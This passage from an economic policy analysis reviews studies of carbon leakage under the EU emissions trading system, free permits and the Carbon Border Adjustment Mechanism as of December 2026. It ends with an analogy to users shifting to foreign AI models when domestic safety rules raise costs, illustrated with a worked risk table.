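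A carbon price can also cause leakage without any production moving. If Europe burns less coal and gas, world prices fall, and people elsewhere burn more.

New technology can reduce leakage. Companies that develop cleaner methods to save on permits may use them in their foreign plants, and other companies may copy them.

Foreign emissions can also fall because a company's plants depend on one another. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, model a company with plants in Europe and elsewhere. A European carbon price raises the company's average cost. The company shifts some work to its foreign plants, but it also raises its prices, sells less and needs less from every plant. In the model,

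% change in foreign emissions = (γ − η) × % rise in average cost

Here γ measures how easily foreign plants can replace European ones, and η is the percentage of sales the company loses when it raises its price by 1%. If γ is 3 and η is 2, a 1% rise in cost increases foreign emissions by 1%. If the foreign plants mostly make parts for the European ones, γ might be only 0.5. Foreign emissions would then fall by 1.5%.

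Some leakage happens within a country. Emissions trading systems usually exempt small plants, so production can shift to them from the larger plants that need permits. Chen and colleagues cite models in which the exempt plants are dirtier.

### What the models predict

Most estimates of the leakage rate are forecasts. Researchers build a mathematical model of an economy and compare its emissions with and without a carbon price. Some models cover every industry, so a higher steel price affects carmakers, wages and the demand for coal. Others describe a single industry in more detail.

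Across 25 modelling studies, Chen and colleagues found leakage rates from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. They warn against applying the mean to any particular scheme. Differences between the studies accounted for about half of the variation. To explain the rest, they used 217 estimates to test which features of a scheme or a model were associated with higher or lower rates.

The predicted leakage rate was nearly 5 percentage points lower when a scheme covered an extra 10% of the world's emissions, because buyers had fewer untaxed suppliers to turn to. Chen and colleagues cite one model in which leakage through lost competitiveness fell from 28% to 3% when China joined the EU's efforts.

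Measures such as a charge on the carbon in imports or a subsidy tied to output lowered the leakage rate by about 9 percentage points. They would therefore reduce the average rate of 27% to about 18%. These measures protect domestic producers' sales, but they do not stop fossil fuels from becoming cheaper elsewhere.

Higher carbon prices were associated with slightly less leakage, though the effect was no longer statistically significant among models that covered only part of the economy. Models of the whole economy predicted leakage rates about 17 percentage points lower than these narrower models, although earlier reviews had found the opposite. Because forecasts depend so much on the choice of model, a single forecast of 10% or 40% is a poor guide to how much leakage a real scheme would cause.

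### What researchers have measured

Studies of what happened after a scheme began have found less leakage. Chen and colleagues grouped the more reliable studies by what might have moved and combined the results within each group.

| What might have moved | Evidence | Combined result |
|---|---|---|
| Trade in goods | 13 estimates from 3 studies | No statistically significant change |
| Emissions within a company | 4 studies | No statistically significant change |
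| Electricity generation in American states outside a scheme | 60 estimates from 4 studies | Small, significant rise from coal; larger but uncertain rise from other sources |
| Investment | 25 estimates from 4 studies | Significant rise outside the schemes |

Forecasts and measurements of leakage agree best for electricity. Several American states limit emissions from power generation, and utilities there can buy power from neighbouring states over existing lines. In one model, leakage from California's scheme was 45%. In the north-east, utilities bought more power from gas-fired plants outside the capped states.

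The investment result is the strongest in the table, but it is not a leakage rate. The studies count new subsidiaries or money invested abroad, and a new subsidiary may be a sales office or a plant that emits little. Some of the studies cover China's regional trial schemes, where companies invested elsewhere within a few years of the schemes starting, even though permits cost only about $5 a tonne.

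Researchers usually measure leakage by comparing companies or products that a scheme covers with similar ones that it doesn't. This comparison can't detect leakage caused by cheaper coal, which affects both groups, though a model can include it. Many models, however, leave out the movement of investment that researchers have measured, because they assume that factories and machines stay in their own country.

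### Inside multinational companies

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, like Hanna, studied multinationals. Their data covered 1,122 companies from 2007 to 2014 and came from the Carbon Disclosure Project, a nonprofit that asks companies on behalf of investors how much they emit in each region.

Of these companies, 261 owned at least one plant covered by the European trading system. The system covers only plants above a certain size, so some of the other companies were in the same industries but did not need permits. If regulated companies were moving emissions out of Europe, the European share of their emissions should have fallen faster than at the others.

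Regulated companies did not shift more of their emissions out of Europe than other companies did. The difference was close to zero, including among manufacturers that the European Commission considered most likely to move. Regulated companies cut their European emissions by about 9% relative to the others, with no significant rise in their emissions elsewhere. Having plants in countries with weak climate policies made no clear difference either.

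Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also calculated how much leakage they could have missed because their data were noisy. They took the largest fall in the European share that the data could not rule out and treated all of it as production moving abroad. On that assumption, leakage accounted for at most 14.4% of the cuts between 2008 and 2014, and at most 6.4% among companies that had European emissions from the start.

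That ceiling is uncertain. In one of the paper's checks, which used only year-to-year changes and allowed for company size, the European share fell by 1.2 percentage points more at regulated companies, a borderline statistically significant result. By the same arithmetic, this implies a leakage rate of roughly 13%, with a ceiling of about 25%. The main results suggest less leakage, and most of the checks are consistent with them.

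The companies reported their own emissions, but their European figures closely matched audited ones. The larger limitation is that the study tracks emissions only within each company. If a German steelmaker loses an order to an unrelated Indian one, its emissions fall in Europe and do not rise elsewhere, so the leakage looks like a genuine cut in the data.

Studies of investment found that a minority of companies shifted investment abroad. Clean Energy Wire's *Little evidence of investment leakage due to EU emissions trade* reports on a study that used confidential central bank records to examine German companies. The vast majority of companies in the EU's emissions trading system did not invest more outside the EU because of the system. The effect was particularly small in energy-intensive industries, where moving a plant is expensive, according to the researcher Nicolas Koch.

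The exception, according to Dechezleprêtre and colleagues' summary of Koch and Basse Mama's research, was a small group of companies with less money tied up in plant and machinery, which did invest more abroad. This matches what Ederington and colleagues found in American trade.

### Suppliers, imports and Africa

Several studies with later data, or with a wider view than a single company, have found leakage.

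Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean (2025), in *Firms' Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes*, studied the customers of regulated industries. French manufacturers that buy steel, cement, glass and chemicals can order them from outside the EU without relocating their own production. Between 2004 and 2019, the share of regulated imports that came from outside the EU rose from 29.7% to 34% for the average manufacturer, relative to unregulated products bought from the same countries. Part of the rise came from companies that found new suppliers outside the EU.

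This helps explain why earlier studies missed it. They found that French companies in the trading system imported no more than companies outside it. But the companies with the most to gain from foreign steel may be those that buy steel, and many of them need no permits.

Liberty Street Economics' *What Can Undermine a Carbon Tax?* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, links the rise to higher carbon prices, but the timing fits only loosely. The effect became statistically significant in 2013, when permits cost about €4, close to their lowest price. Companies may have been preparing for stricter rules, since the EU tightened the system that year. But a glut of cheap Chinese steel in the following years could also have raised imports of regulated products more than imports of other products. The study measures where imports came from, so it cannot show how many tonnes of carbon moved.

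Hanyi Wang (2025), in *Carbon leakage through supply chain adjustments*, found a smaller, temporary effect. When the EU unexpectedly tightened its carbon policy, the share of carbon-intensive inputs that European industries bought from eight emerging economies, including China and India, rose by about 0.2 percentage points over two years and then returned to normal. Industries that used little carbon responded about as much as those that used a lot, which is odd if carbon costs drove the change. Wang suggests that effects may have spread between industries through their suppliers.

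Känzig, Marenz and Olbert (2024), in *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries*, studied more than 1,500 multinationals and their nearly 16,000 African subsidiaries between 2010 and 2019. Few African plants report their emissions, so the researchers used maps of emissions around each site. They estimated each company's exposure to carbon pricing from where in Europe it had held its assets before 2010, because carbon taxes and the coverage of the emissions trading system differ between countries.

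When a company's exposure to European carbon prices rose by one standard deviation, a typical difference between companies, emissions around its African subsidiaries rose by more than 2%. After France introduced a carbon tax in 2014, emissions grew about 2.4% more around French-owned sites than around German-owned ones. The companies also invested less in Europe while their worldwide investment stayed about the same, which is consistent with their having moved some of their work.

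These results seem to conflict with those of Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, but both could be right. The African study covers later years and includes national carbon taxes. A 2% rise around African sites could also be too small to detect in a multinational's total emissions outside Europe, which include its plants in Asia and America. If African emissions were 5% of that total, a 2% rise would add only 0.1%.

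Trade data give a similar result. Wang and Kuusi (2024), in *Trade flows, carbon leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System*, found that the trading system raised the carbon content of EU imports and lowered that of exports. The total carbon in the EU's trade rose moderately.

*Benefits and costs of the ETS in the EU* (Böning, Di Nino and Folger, 2023), a working paper by European Central Bank staff, estimates that the EU's emissions trading system cut emissions in regulated European industries by 2 to 2.5 percentage points a year. It also estimates that emissions from the same industries outside the EU rose by more than enough to offset this cut, which would imply a leakage rate of over 100%.

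The evidence does not support such a high rate. Emissions from heavy industry outside Europe grew after 2005 mainly because of China's construction boom, and most of that growth would have happened without a European carbon price. Böning and colleagues allowed for earlier trends in each country and industry, but a boom that sped up after 2005 would still look like leakage. Their comparison shows that Europe and the rest of the world diverged, but not how much of the divergence the trading system caused.

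In *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade*, Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues assembled carbon prices for aluminium, cement and steel plants in 140 countries. They found that a rise of $1 a tonne cut emissions from cement and steel plants by 1.3% on average, and they calculate that leakage through trade offset about 13% of the cut. At those rates, if the price rose by $10, a plant that had emitted 100 tonnes would emit about 13 tonnes less, and emissions abroad would rise by about 1.7 tonnes. They call the leakage figure a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and it leaves out leakage through fuel prices and investment.

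### Kyoto and the size of the cut

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, set binding emissions limits only for a group of mostly rich countries. In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2015) estimated how much carbon was emitted to make goods traded between countries. After countries accepted a limit, the carbon in their imports from countries without one rose by about 8%. Part of the rise came from dirtier imports, which carried about 3% more carbon for the same value of goods, according to an earlier version of the paper.

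Calculating a leakage rate from this requires an estimate of how much the treaty cut emissions at home, which proved much harder to pin down. In a VoxEU column, the two economists put the cut at between zero and 9%, depending on the method. The same rise in imports cancelled about 40% of the cut under their middle estimate of about 2.85%, and about 12% under the largest plausible estimate.

Aichele and Felbermayr (2012) used a different method and found an even worse result. They compared a country's own emissions with its carbon footprint, which counts the emissions caused by everything its people consume, including imports. Countries already willing to cut emissions may have been more likely to accept limits, which would make the treaty look more effective than it was. To avoid this problem, they used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would commit.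 A country that joins one treaty is more likely to join another, but joining the court should not itself change a country's emissions.

By this method, the treaty cut domestic emissions in the committed countries by about 7% but left their carbon footprints unchanged, because more of the carbon their people were responsible for came from abroad. The two economists concluded that the treaty had at best no effect on world emissions.

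Later work makes that conclusion less secure. *The effects of the Kyoto Protocol on the carbon trade balance* re-estimated the earlier results and found that they depended heavily on Eastern European countries. It put leakage at slightly more than 4% of the carbon in trade, which is a different measure from leakage as a share of the domestic cut in emissions. Tao Wang (2019) found that committed countries exported less to the United States in carbon-intensive industries, but saw little sign that other countries came to specialise in those industries. Many countries ratified the treaty around 2002, just after China joined the World Trade Organization and began to export far more, so the effects of the two events are difficult to separate, even in studies that allow for differences between countries.

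### Cheap permits and free ones

The early European studies may have found small effects more because permit prices were low than because companies were unwilling to move. In the system's first phase, from 2005 to 2007, the EU issued too many permits and companies could not save them for later, so the price collapsed. It recovered to about €24 in 2008 but fell to about €4 in 2013. Verde (2020) surveyed the research in *The Impact of the EU Emissions Trading System on Competitiveness* and found no evidence of significant leakage, but noted that most of the data came from before 2013 and that few researchers had looked at long-term investment.

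Many of the companies most likely to move received most of their permits free, so that they would stay. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite research suggesting that the EU gave away more permits than this required. Their study therefore shows that a modest carbon price with generous protection caused little leakage among multinationals, but not what the same companies would have done if they had paid for every permit.

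Permits have since become much more expensive. The European Commission puts the average price at about €80 in 2022 and 2023 and €65 in 2024, and RiEnergia, an Italian energy publication, reported prices of €82 to €85 in August 2026. Making a tonne of steel in a blast furnace emits roughly two tonnes of carbon dioxide. A steelmaker that had to buy all its permits would have paid about €8 per tonne of steel in 2013 and would pay more than €160 now. Steel sells for several hundred euros a tonne.

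Leakage at the new carbon prices can't be estimated by extending the trend from the old ones in a straight line. In the model by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, leakage first rises with the carbon price, then falls, then rises again. At a low price, cleaner technology costs more than it saves, so a company doesn't invest in it and shifts a little production abroad. At a higher price, the company invests in cleaner methods and uses them in its foreign plants too, which lowers emissions there. At a very high price, so little of its production remains in Europe that the investment no longer pays, and emissions abroad rise again.

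Their data weakly support the first part of this story. Regulated companies' emissions began to fall in Europe once permits cost more than about €10, and elsewhere at about €13. Permits never cost much more than €24 in the years they studied, so the data cannot show where the final rise would begin, if it exists.

Later research has not filled that gap. The data in the studies of French importers and African subsidiaries both end in 2019, when permits cost about €25. If a company decided not to rebuild a plant in 2023, when permits cost over three times as much, any replacement built elsewhere may take years to appear in the figures.

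## How border adjustments and free permits work, and what they achieve

European governments worried about leakage long before permits cost €80, and they gave factories free permits from the start of the trading system in 2005. In January 2026 the EU began to replace those free permits with the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), which charges importers for the carbon dioxide that foreign factories emit in making their goods.

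### Free permits

A free permit is worth as much as a bought one, because its owner can sell it. Whether free permits keep production at home therefore depends on how the government hands them out.

Suppose a steelworks emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and a permit to emit one tonne costs €80. If the government gives the company a fixed number of free permits every year, making each tonne of steel still uses up two permits that the company could have sold for €160. The free permits make the company richer, but it has as much reason to cut production as if it had bought them all.

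Now suppose the government gives the company 1.5 free permits for each tonne of steel it makes. The company has to buy only half a permit per tonne, for €40, so it can compete more easily with foreign steel. It still has the same incentive to become cleaner, since cutting emissions from 2 tonnes to 1.5 per tonne of steel saves €40 with or without free permits. But the carbon cost in the price of steel is €40 instead of €160, so a builder has less reason to use steel sparingly or switch to timber. The government also gives up the money it could have raised by selling the permits.

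The EU's rules for 2013 to 2020 fell between these two approaches. Martin, Muûls and colleagues (2013), in *Industry Compensation Under Relocation Risk*, a working paper that the *American Economic Review* published the following year, set out the formula:

free permits = benchmark × past output × reduction factor × correction factor

The benchmark was the average emissions per tonne of product at the cleanest 10% of European plants, so dirtier plants had to buy permits for the difference. The correction factor kept the total number of free permits within the EU's cap. A plant received its full allocation until its output had fallen by half, when it lost half of its free permits. It lost the rest once output had fallen by 90%. This gave companies a reason to keep plants open but little reason to run them at full capacity. Australia, California and New Zealand tied free permits to current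 output instead.

### Paying companies that would have stayed

The EU had planned to reduce free permits to 80% of the benchmark amount in 2013 and 30% in 2020. After carbon-intensive industries objected, lawmakers agreed to keep the figure at 100% for any industry they judged to be at risk of leakage. A steelworks with a benchmark of 1.5 permits per tonne and past output of a million tonnes would have received about a million extra permits in 2020 as a result, worth about €30 million at the price the EU assumed.

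An industry could qualify if permits would cost it a lot relative to its value added, if it traded heavily with countries outside the EU, or if it met lower thresholds on both measures. Martin and colleagues tested these criteria by interviewing managers at 761 manufacturers in six European countries, using a method designed to reduce the bias in ordinary surveys. In most industries, the average company expected carbon pricing to cut its production or jobs by well under 10%. There was no industry in which the average company expected to close and move out of Europe.

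Companies with high carbon costs reported greater risk, but those in heavily traded industries did not. Yet most of the industries that kept their free permits qualified through trade alone. Martin and colleagues calculated that governments could have raised about €3 billion more a year by giving these industries free permits only if they also had at least moderate carbon costs. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated the total overpayment at about €6.7 billion a year.

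The EU overpaid partly because it gave free permits to industries it considered at risk of leaving, without asking whether the permits would change companies' decisions. Suppose one company has a 30% chance of leaving however many permits it receives, and another has a 10% chance that a few permits would reduce to zero. A government trying to keep production at home should give the permits to the second company, although the first is more likely to leave. Martin and colleagues estimated that allocating permits this way would more than halve the expected job losses at no extra cost.

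This is a measured case of regulatory chill, because lawmakers weakened a rule to prevent departures that mostly would not have happened. Companies had a reason to overstate their costs, since this could get them more free permits. If some managers exaggerated in the interviews too, the true risk was even lower. But the chill mainly affected who paid for emissions, and had less effect on how much factories polluted, because the cap on total emissions still applied. The interviews took place when permits were much cheaper, so the same companies might be more willing to leave now.

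The pressure to give away permits continues. Euronews' *Five EU states push Brussels to ease carbon costs for industry* (2026) reported on a campaign by national governments in September. Neder (2026) writes in *EU ETS amendments* that free permits would increase under both the European Commission's July review of the trading system and a draft by Peter Liese, who leads the European Parliament's work on the system. Liese argued that industry needs the money to become cleaner. Neder works for Sandbag, a climate campaign group that opposes the change.

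### The charge on a tonne of steel

The border charge covers imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. An authorised importer must declare how much carbon dioxide plants emitted in making the goods, using verified figures from the plant or the Commission's default values. For steel, aluminium and hydrogen, the scheme counts the plant's own emissions but not those from generating the electricity it uses.

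The importer then has to hand in one certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide. The certificate price for each quarter of 2026 is the average price at the EU's permit auctions in that quarter (European Commission, *First CBAM certificate price is now available*, 2026). It was €75.36 in the first quarter and €75.28 in the second (EUROMETAL, *European Commission announces Q2 2026 CBAM certificate price*), and €82.32 in the third (Crane, *SKDM’de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro*, 2026).

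Two deductions reduce the number of certificates. One reflects the free permits that European producers of the same goods still receive, so that importers don't pay for emissions that their European rivals can cover for nothing. The other reflects any carbon price already paid abroad. For one tonne of steel,

certificates owed = emissions − free-permit adjustment − (carbon price paid abroad ÷ certificate price)

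*The Global Effects of Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanisms* (Clausing, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) puts average emissions per tonne of steel at 2.4 tonnes for a blast furnace, which makes steel from iron ore and coal, and 0.9 tonnes for an electric arc furnace, which mostly melts scrap. The table applies the third-quarter price to these averages. The free-permit adjustment and the foreign carbon price are invented.

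| One tonne of imported steel | Certificates | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Blast furnace, no deductions | 2.40 | €198 |
| Blast furnace, European rivals still get 1.35 free permits | 1.05 | €86 |
| Blast furnace, no free permits, €24 already paid abroad | 2.11 | €174 |
| Electric arc furnace, no deductions | 0.90 | €74 |

Clausing and colleagues include emissions from electricity in their analysis, so the real charge would be lower, especially for the electric arc furnace. Under the timetable they describe, free permits for these industries will end by 2035, and importers will therefore pay the full charge only in the mid-2030s. The second row is a better guide to the early years. If the EU gives its own steelworks more free permits, as proposed in 2026, importers will owe less.

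The Commission settled the rules for deducting foreign carbon prices in November 2026. Haas (2026), in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, reports that the Commission will recognise schemes in China, India, South Korea, Turkey, Britain and several other countries. A foreign scheme counts only if it is binding and applies to goods sold at home as well as exports. Otherwise a government could tax only the steel bound for Europe, collect money that would have gone to the EU, and leave the rest of its industry untaxed. Importers can deduct only what the producer paid after free permits, refunds and other compensation, and an independent certifier must check claims based on actual payments. An importer that uses default values for emissions must also use the Commission's default figure for the foreign carbon price.

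### The scheme in December 2026

Importers have incurred charges since January 2026 but have not yet bought any certificates. Ricardo Silva of the steel trade website EUROMETAL reported in *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable* (2026) that sales begin on 1 February 2027. The legal website Mondaq gives 30 September 2027 as the deadline for declaring 2026 imports and handing in the certificates. The penalty for missing certificates is €100 per tonne of carbon dioxide, rising with inflation.

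On 1 December, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's governments agreed to extend the charge to 417 products made largely of steel or aluminium, starting in 2028. According to EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026), a product qualifies if it meets three tests:

1. Carbon costs make up at least 5% of its total cost.
2. Imports supply at least 10% of the EU market.
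3. Making it causes at least 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions.

The extension would raise the value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion a year. The Parliament and the governments still have to adopt it formally.

Other countries are joining or copying the scheme. Silva's *EU to extend CBAM to Norway and Iceland from 2027* (2026) reports that the two countries will apply it from January 2027. Britain plans to start its own charge on the same day and to exempt goods from the EU, the European Economic Area and Switzerland, according to Silva's *UK proposes CBAM exemption for EU, EEA, Swiss steel* (2026).

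### What the charge does to leakage

Because no certificates have been sold, most estimates of the scheme's effects still come from models. Clausing and colleagues built a model from data on nearly all the world's aluminium and steel plants, and used it to compare a $100 carbon tax in Europe with and without a border charge.

| Effect of a $100 European carbon tax | No border charge | With border charge |
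|---|---|---|
| Fall in European producers' surplus | $23.07 billion | $22.07 billion |
| Fall in world emissions | 17.12 million tonnes | 18.45 million tonnes |
| Cost of cutting one more tonne | $144 | $131 |

The border charge improves every figure slightly. European producers recover about 4% of what the carbon tax costs them, and world emissions fall by about 8% more than they would without the charge.

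Other models predict larger effects. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *How the EU’s carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally* reports that leakage falls from 40% to 15% when the EU adds the border charge. Walczak, Huremović and Rungi (2025) estimate that the full charge could help cut emissions by 5.19%. The cut would have been 8.84% if companies didn't use international supply chains to switch to carbon-intensive inputs that the charge doesn't cover.

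The results differ partly because the models include different things. Clausing and colleagues study two industries, while PIK's figures cover EU climate policy as a whole. PIK's drop of 25 percentage points is also well above the average of about 9 points for such measures in the forecasts that Chen and colleagues reviewed.

The models' results are more consistent on which suppliers lose sales. An article by Paola Rochi describes a shift towards European production and imports from cleaner countries, at the expense of China and India. One adviser at the consultancy EY, which advises companies on such rules, believes that steel trade is already changing, according to Silva's *UK and EU carbon border rules reshape steel trade flows* (2026).

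### Whether other countries follow

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, find that adding border taxes to countries' own carbon taxes would cut world emissions by a further 1.3% if governments set the border taxes as well as possible. This is only 3.4% of what the world could gain by replacing carbon taxes that serve each country's own interest with a globally ideal one.

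They give three reasons. A tax based on a country's average emissions doesn't reward an individual factory for becoming cleaner. A border tax doesn't apply to goods that never cross a border, such as most cement and electricity. And border taxes can't stop the leakage that comes from cheaper fossil fuels. The first reason applies less to the EU's scheme, which lets importers use a plant's own emissions figures, but the other two apply in full.

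A border charge could achieve much more by persuading other governments to price carbon. In the model by Clausing and colleagues, world emissions fall by more than 330 million tonnes if China joins Europe in charging $100, about 18 times the fall if Europe acts alone. But border charges cut China's cost of joining by only 7%, from $19.69 billion to $18.22 billion, so China would need another reason to join, such as the climate benefit.

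The discount is small partly because most steel doesn't go to the EU. Suppose a country makes 10 million tonnes of blast-furnace steel a year, emitting 2.4 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, and sells one million tonnes to the EU. A carbon tax of €10 per tonne of CO2 would raise €240 million, but only €24 million of that would otherwise have gone to the EU in border charges. The country's steelworks would pay the other €216 million on steel sold outside the EU, which faces no border charge.

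Some evidence suggests that governments have responded. *Carbon pricing beyond borders* (2026), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, compared 163 countries between 2014 and 2025. Countries that sold more of the covered goods to the EU announced more carbon pricing policies after the Commission previewed its plan in 2019. A rise of one percentage point in a country's exposure raised the probability of adopting such a policy by about 2%. The effect was concentrated in high-income and upper-middle-income countries. However, announcing a policy is easier than putting a working carbon price in place, and a country can adopt a price too low to change what its factories do.

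Fischer and Mehling (2026), in *Recognizing Third-Country Carbon Prices Under the European CBAM*, think this influence on other governments may be the scheme's most important effect on the climate. They argue that the influence depends on how the EU credits foreign carbon prices. Strict rules give foreign governments little credit for schemes that hand out most permits free, while generous rules let in goods that face a lower carbon price than European producers pay.

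### Climate clubs

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a stronger incentive, a climate club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price, trade freely with one another and impose tariffs on everyone else. A border adjustment charges for the carbon in a particular product, so a clean foreign factory pays little, whereas a club's tariff penalises a whole country for staying out and is meant to make that cost more than joining.

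Farrokhi and Lashkaripour model the club as a game in which a few founding members move first. Every other country then compares the cost of a higher carbon tax at home with the cost of the club's tariffs, and those that stay out can retaliate with their own tariffs. Countries refuse to join if the club demands too high a carbon price, but members achieve little if the price is too low, so Farrokhi and Lashkaripour look for the highest price that every country would accept. At that price, no country has to impose a tariff.

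If the EU and the United States founded the club, that price would be $53 a tonne, and world emissions would fall by 18.6%. With China as a third founder, the price would be $89 and emissions would fall by 28%, which is 68% of the ideal cut. A club founded by the EU alone would achieve about 33% of the ideal cut.

These results depend on governments carrying out the threat. A founding country would have to impose costly tariffs on trading partners that refused to join, and voters might not support that for long. The larger numbers also depend on the United States and China adopting a substantial carbon price as founders, before facing any pressure to do so.

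### Gaps in the charge

A foreign company can avoid much of the charge without cutting any emissions. Suppose a steelmaker has been selling steel from both an electric arc furnace and a blast furnace in every market. If it sends only the electric arc steel to Europe, it saves about €123 a tonne, and its total emissions stay the same. Clausing and colleagues account for this reshuffling, which is one reason they find such modest effects.

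One remedy is to charge all importers from a country based on that country's average emissions, so that companies gain nothing by filling European orders from their cleaner plants. Clausing and colleagues find that this works as well as charging by plant. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour consider it a weakness to charge by country average, because it gives no factory a reason to become cleaner. Both can be right, because plants in the main simulations by Clausing and colleagues can redirect their sales but can't become cleaner. Clausing and colleagues estimate that the policy would cut emissions by 40% more if a $100 carbon price led companies to make new plants 10% cleaner. The better design therefore depends on whether foreign companies respond mainly by redirecting their steel or by making their plants cleaner.

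The charge also protects European steelworks only within the EU, whereas free permits lower their costs wherever they sell. As free permits disappear, a German company selling steel in Brazil will pay for its carbon while its rivals there may not. It may also face lower prices, because steel that the charge keeps out of Europe will be sold elsewhere. The German Steel Federation welcomed the December deal but wants a permanent solution for steel producers and customers that export (Silva 2026, *WV Stahl supports the expansion of CBAM and calls for solutions*). The EU could refund exporters' carbon costs, but a full refund would remove the reason to make exported steel more cleanly, and other countries might challenge it as an export subsidy.

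Goods made further down the supply chain create another gap. If the EU charges for imported steel but not for imported washing machines, a European washing-machine maker pays more for its steel while its foreign rivals don't. Washing-machine production could then move abroad. The 417 new products address this problem. *EU widens CBAM to 417 downstream goods, retains safeguard clause* (Silva, 2026) reports that the Commission had proposed about 180 and the Parliament 457. Any list leaves some products just outside it, and a longer list means more importers have to trace the emissions in every component. A product with carbon costs of 4% stays out under the 5% test, but its makers also have less reason to move because the cost is smaller.

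### Fairness, trade law and protection

Clausing and colleagues find that aluminium and steel plants in poorer countries emit about as much per tonne as those in richer ones, so the border charge does not single out poorer countries, which have contributed less to climate change. Some countries still lose, however. In their model, adding the charge costs Indian producers $79 million because Indian production emits more than average. A World Bank index cited in the same paper ranks Zimbabwe, Ukraine, Georgia, Mozambique and India as the most exposed.

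Poorer countries may find it harder to avoid the charge, even when their emissions are the same. The Bruegel working paper suggests that they lack the technical and institutional means to set up carbon pricing. If so, the EU will collect money that a richer country would have kept by pricing carbon at home. A small producer that can't afford to measure its emissions also has to accept the default values. The EU could answer much of this objection by spending some of the revenue on measurement and cleaner equipment in those countries.

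World Trade Organization (WTO) rules forbid a government to treat foreign goods worse than similar domestic ones or to favour one member over another, though they allow some exceptions for environmental measures. The EU defends its border charge on the grounds that importers pay the same carbon price as European producers and get credit for carbon prices paid abroad. Free permits therefore have to shrink as the charge grows, since a European steelworks with both free permits and full border protection would be better off than its foreign rivals. Opponents can reply that steel is the same product however it is made, and that measuring emissions costs foreign producers more. Russia filed a WTO complaint about the charge in May 2025.

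The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, treats the charge as interventionist trade policy. Such critics worry that protected industries will shape the rules, and European steelmakers have indeed supported a longer list of covered goods. The matching price limits how far this can go, because an importer with verified figures owes no more per tonne of carbon than a European producer does. The small gain to European producers in the model by Clausing and colleagues also suggests that the charge protects them only weakly. The power to grant exemptions is a greater danger than the charge itself. Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) reports that the December deal allows temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances", a clause that Silva says members of the Parliament tried to remove. Industries that buy imported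 steel or fertiliser will have a reason to claim that such circumstances have arisen. A foreign company deciding whether to build a cleaner furnace will have to consider whether the charge will still apply when the furnace is ready.

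## What the environmental evidence implies for AI

Strict environmental rules moved less production abroad than lawmakers feared, mostly because complying cost the average factory little, while moving would have cost a lot. AI developers may also find safety rules cheap to follow, but their customers can switch to a foreign model far more easily than a factory can move abroad.

| What limits relocation | Factories under environmental rules | AI models under safety rules |
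|---|---|---|
| Cost of following the rule | About 1% of spending on materials in the average American industry, but a large share of the price of steel if the steelmaker buys every carbon permit | About 1% of computing for the newest filters, and more for heavy monitoring or a delayed release |
| Cost of moving | A new plant | Often one line of code, plus checks that the product still works |
| Transport | Keeps heavy goods such as cement near their customers | Almost free |
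| Visibility of harm | Officials can measure smoke or lead near the plant | Victims may never learn which model an attacker used |

The low cost of safety work is the best reason to expect little leakage in AI, but it doesn't guarantee it. American battery recyclers seem to have faced a cost of only about $10 per tonne of lead, and exports of used batteries to Mexico still quadrupled. Batteries are easy to ship and language models are even easier, so AI resembles battery recycling more than cement.

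A factory owner who wants to escape a rule has to build somewhere else, and often waits until the old plant wears out, but an AI buyer can switch without building anything. The closest parallel in the environmental studies is the French manufacturers that kept their plants at home and ordered more of their steel and cement from outside the EU. That shift took 15 years and amounted to about four percentage points of their regulated imports. AI buyers choose among new models every few months, so leakage in AI could appear within weeks.

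Contracts, security reviews and habit make buyers slow to switch models, which may be why many passed up large savings from open models in 2025. These obstacles are weaker than the cost of a paper mill, because software that switches models automatically could remove much of the trouble.

Pollution such as lead does most of its harm near the plant, where officials can measure it and voters can complain. But when someone uses a downloaded model to write phishing emails, the victims may not know a model was involved, so a government would struggle to tell whether its rule had shifted harm to foreign models. Harm from foreign models can also reach the country that wrote the rule. A hacker can use a foreign model to attack an American hospital, whereas lead from a Mexican recycler mostly stays in Mexico.

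Safer methods can also spread abroad, as cleaner technology does. Z.ai's precautions with GLM-5.3, for example, resembled those of American developers. If a rule leads domestic developers to invent safer methods and foreign developers copy them, the risk from foreign models falls, and the leakage rate could be negative.

### An illustrative leakage rate

No one has measured leakage from an AI safety rule, but a simple example shows what it would depend on. Suppose a country uses 100 units of domestic AI a year and each unit carries a risk of 1, so the total risk is 100. A new rule requires domestic developers to do safety work that cuts the risk to 0.7 per unit. Foreign models, which the rule doesn't cover, carry a risk of 1.2 per unit. The safety work raises domestic prices, and for every 1% rise, 1.5% of domestic use moves to foreign models.

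| Price rise | Units that move | Risk from domestic models | Added risk from foreign models | Total risk | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 | 0% |
| 2% | 3 | 67.9 | 3.6 | 71.5 | 11% |
| 20% | 30 | 49 | 36 | 85 | 71% |
| 40% | 60 | 28 | 72 | 100 | 100% |

If prices rise by 2%, the rule cuts total risk by 28.5, almost as much as if nobody had switched. If prices rise by 20%, total risk still falls by 15, even though the leakage rate is 71%. Domestic risk falls by 51 in that case, 30 from safer models and 21 from customers leaving. Each unit that moves adds 0.5 to total risk, the difference between 1.2 and 0.7, so the gain of 30 from safer models disappears once 60 units have moved.

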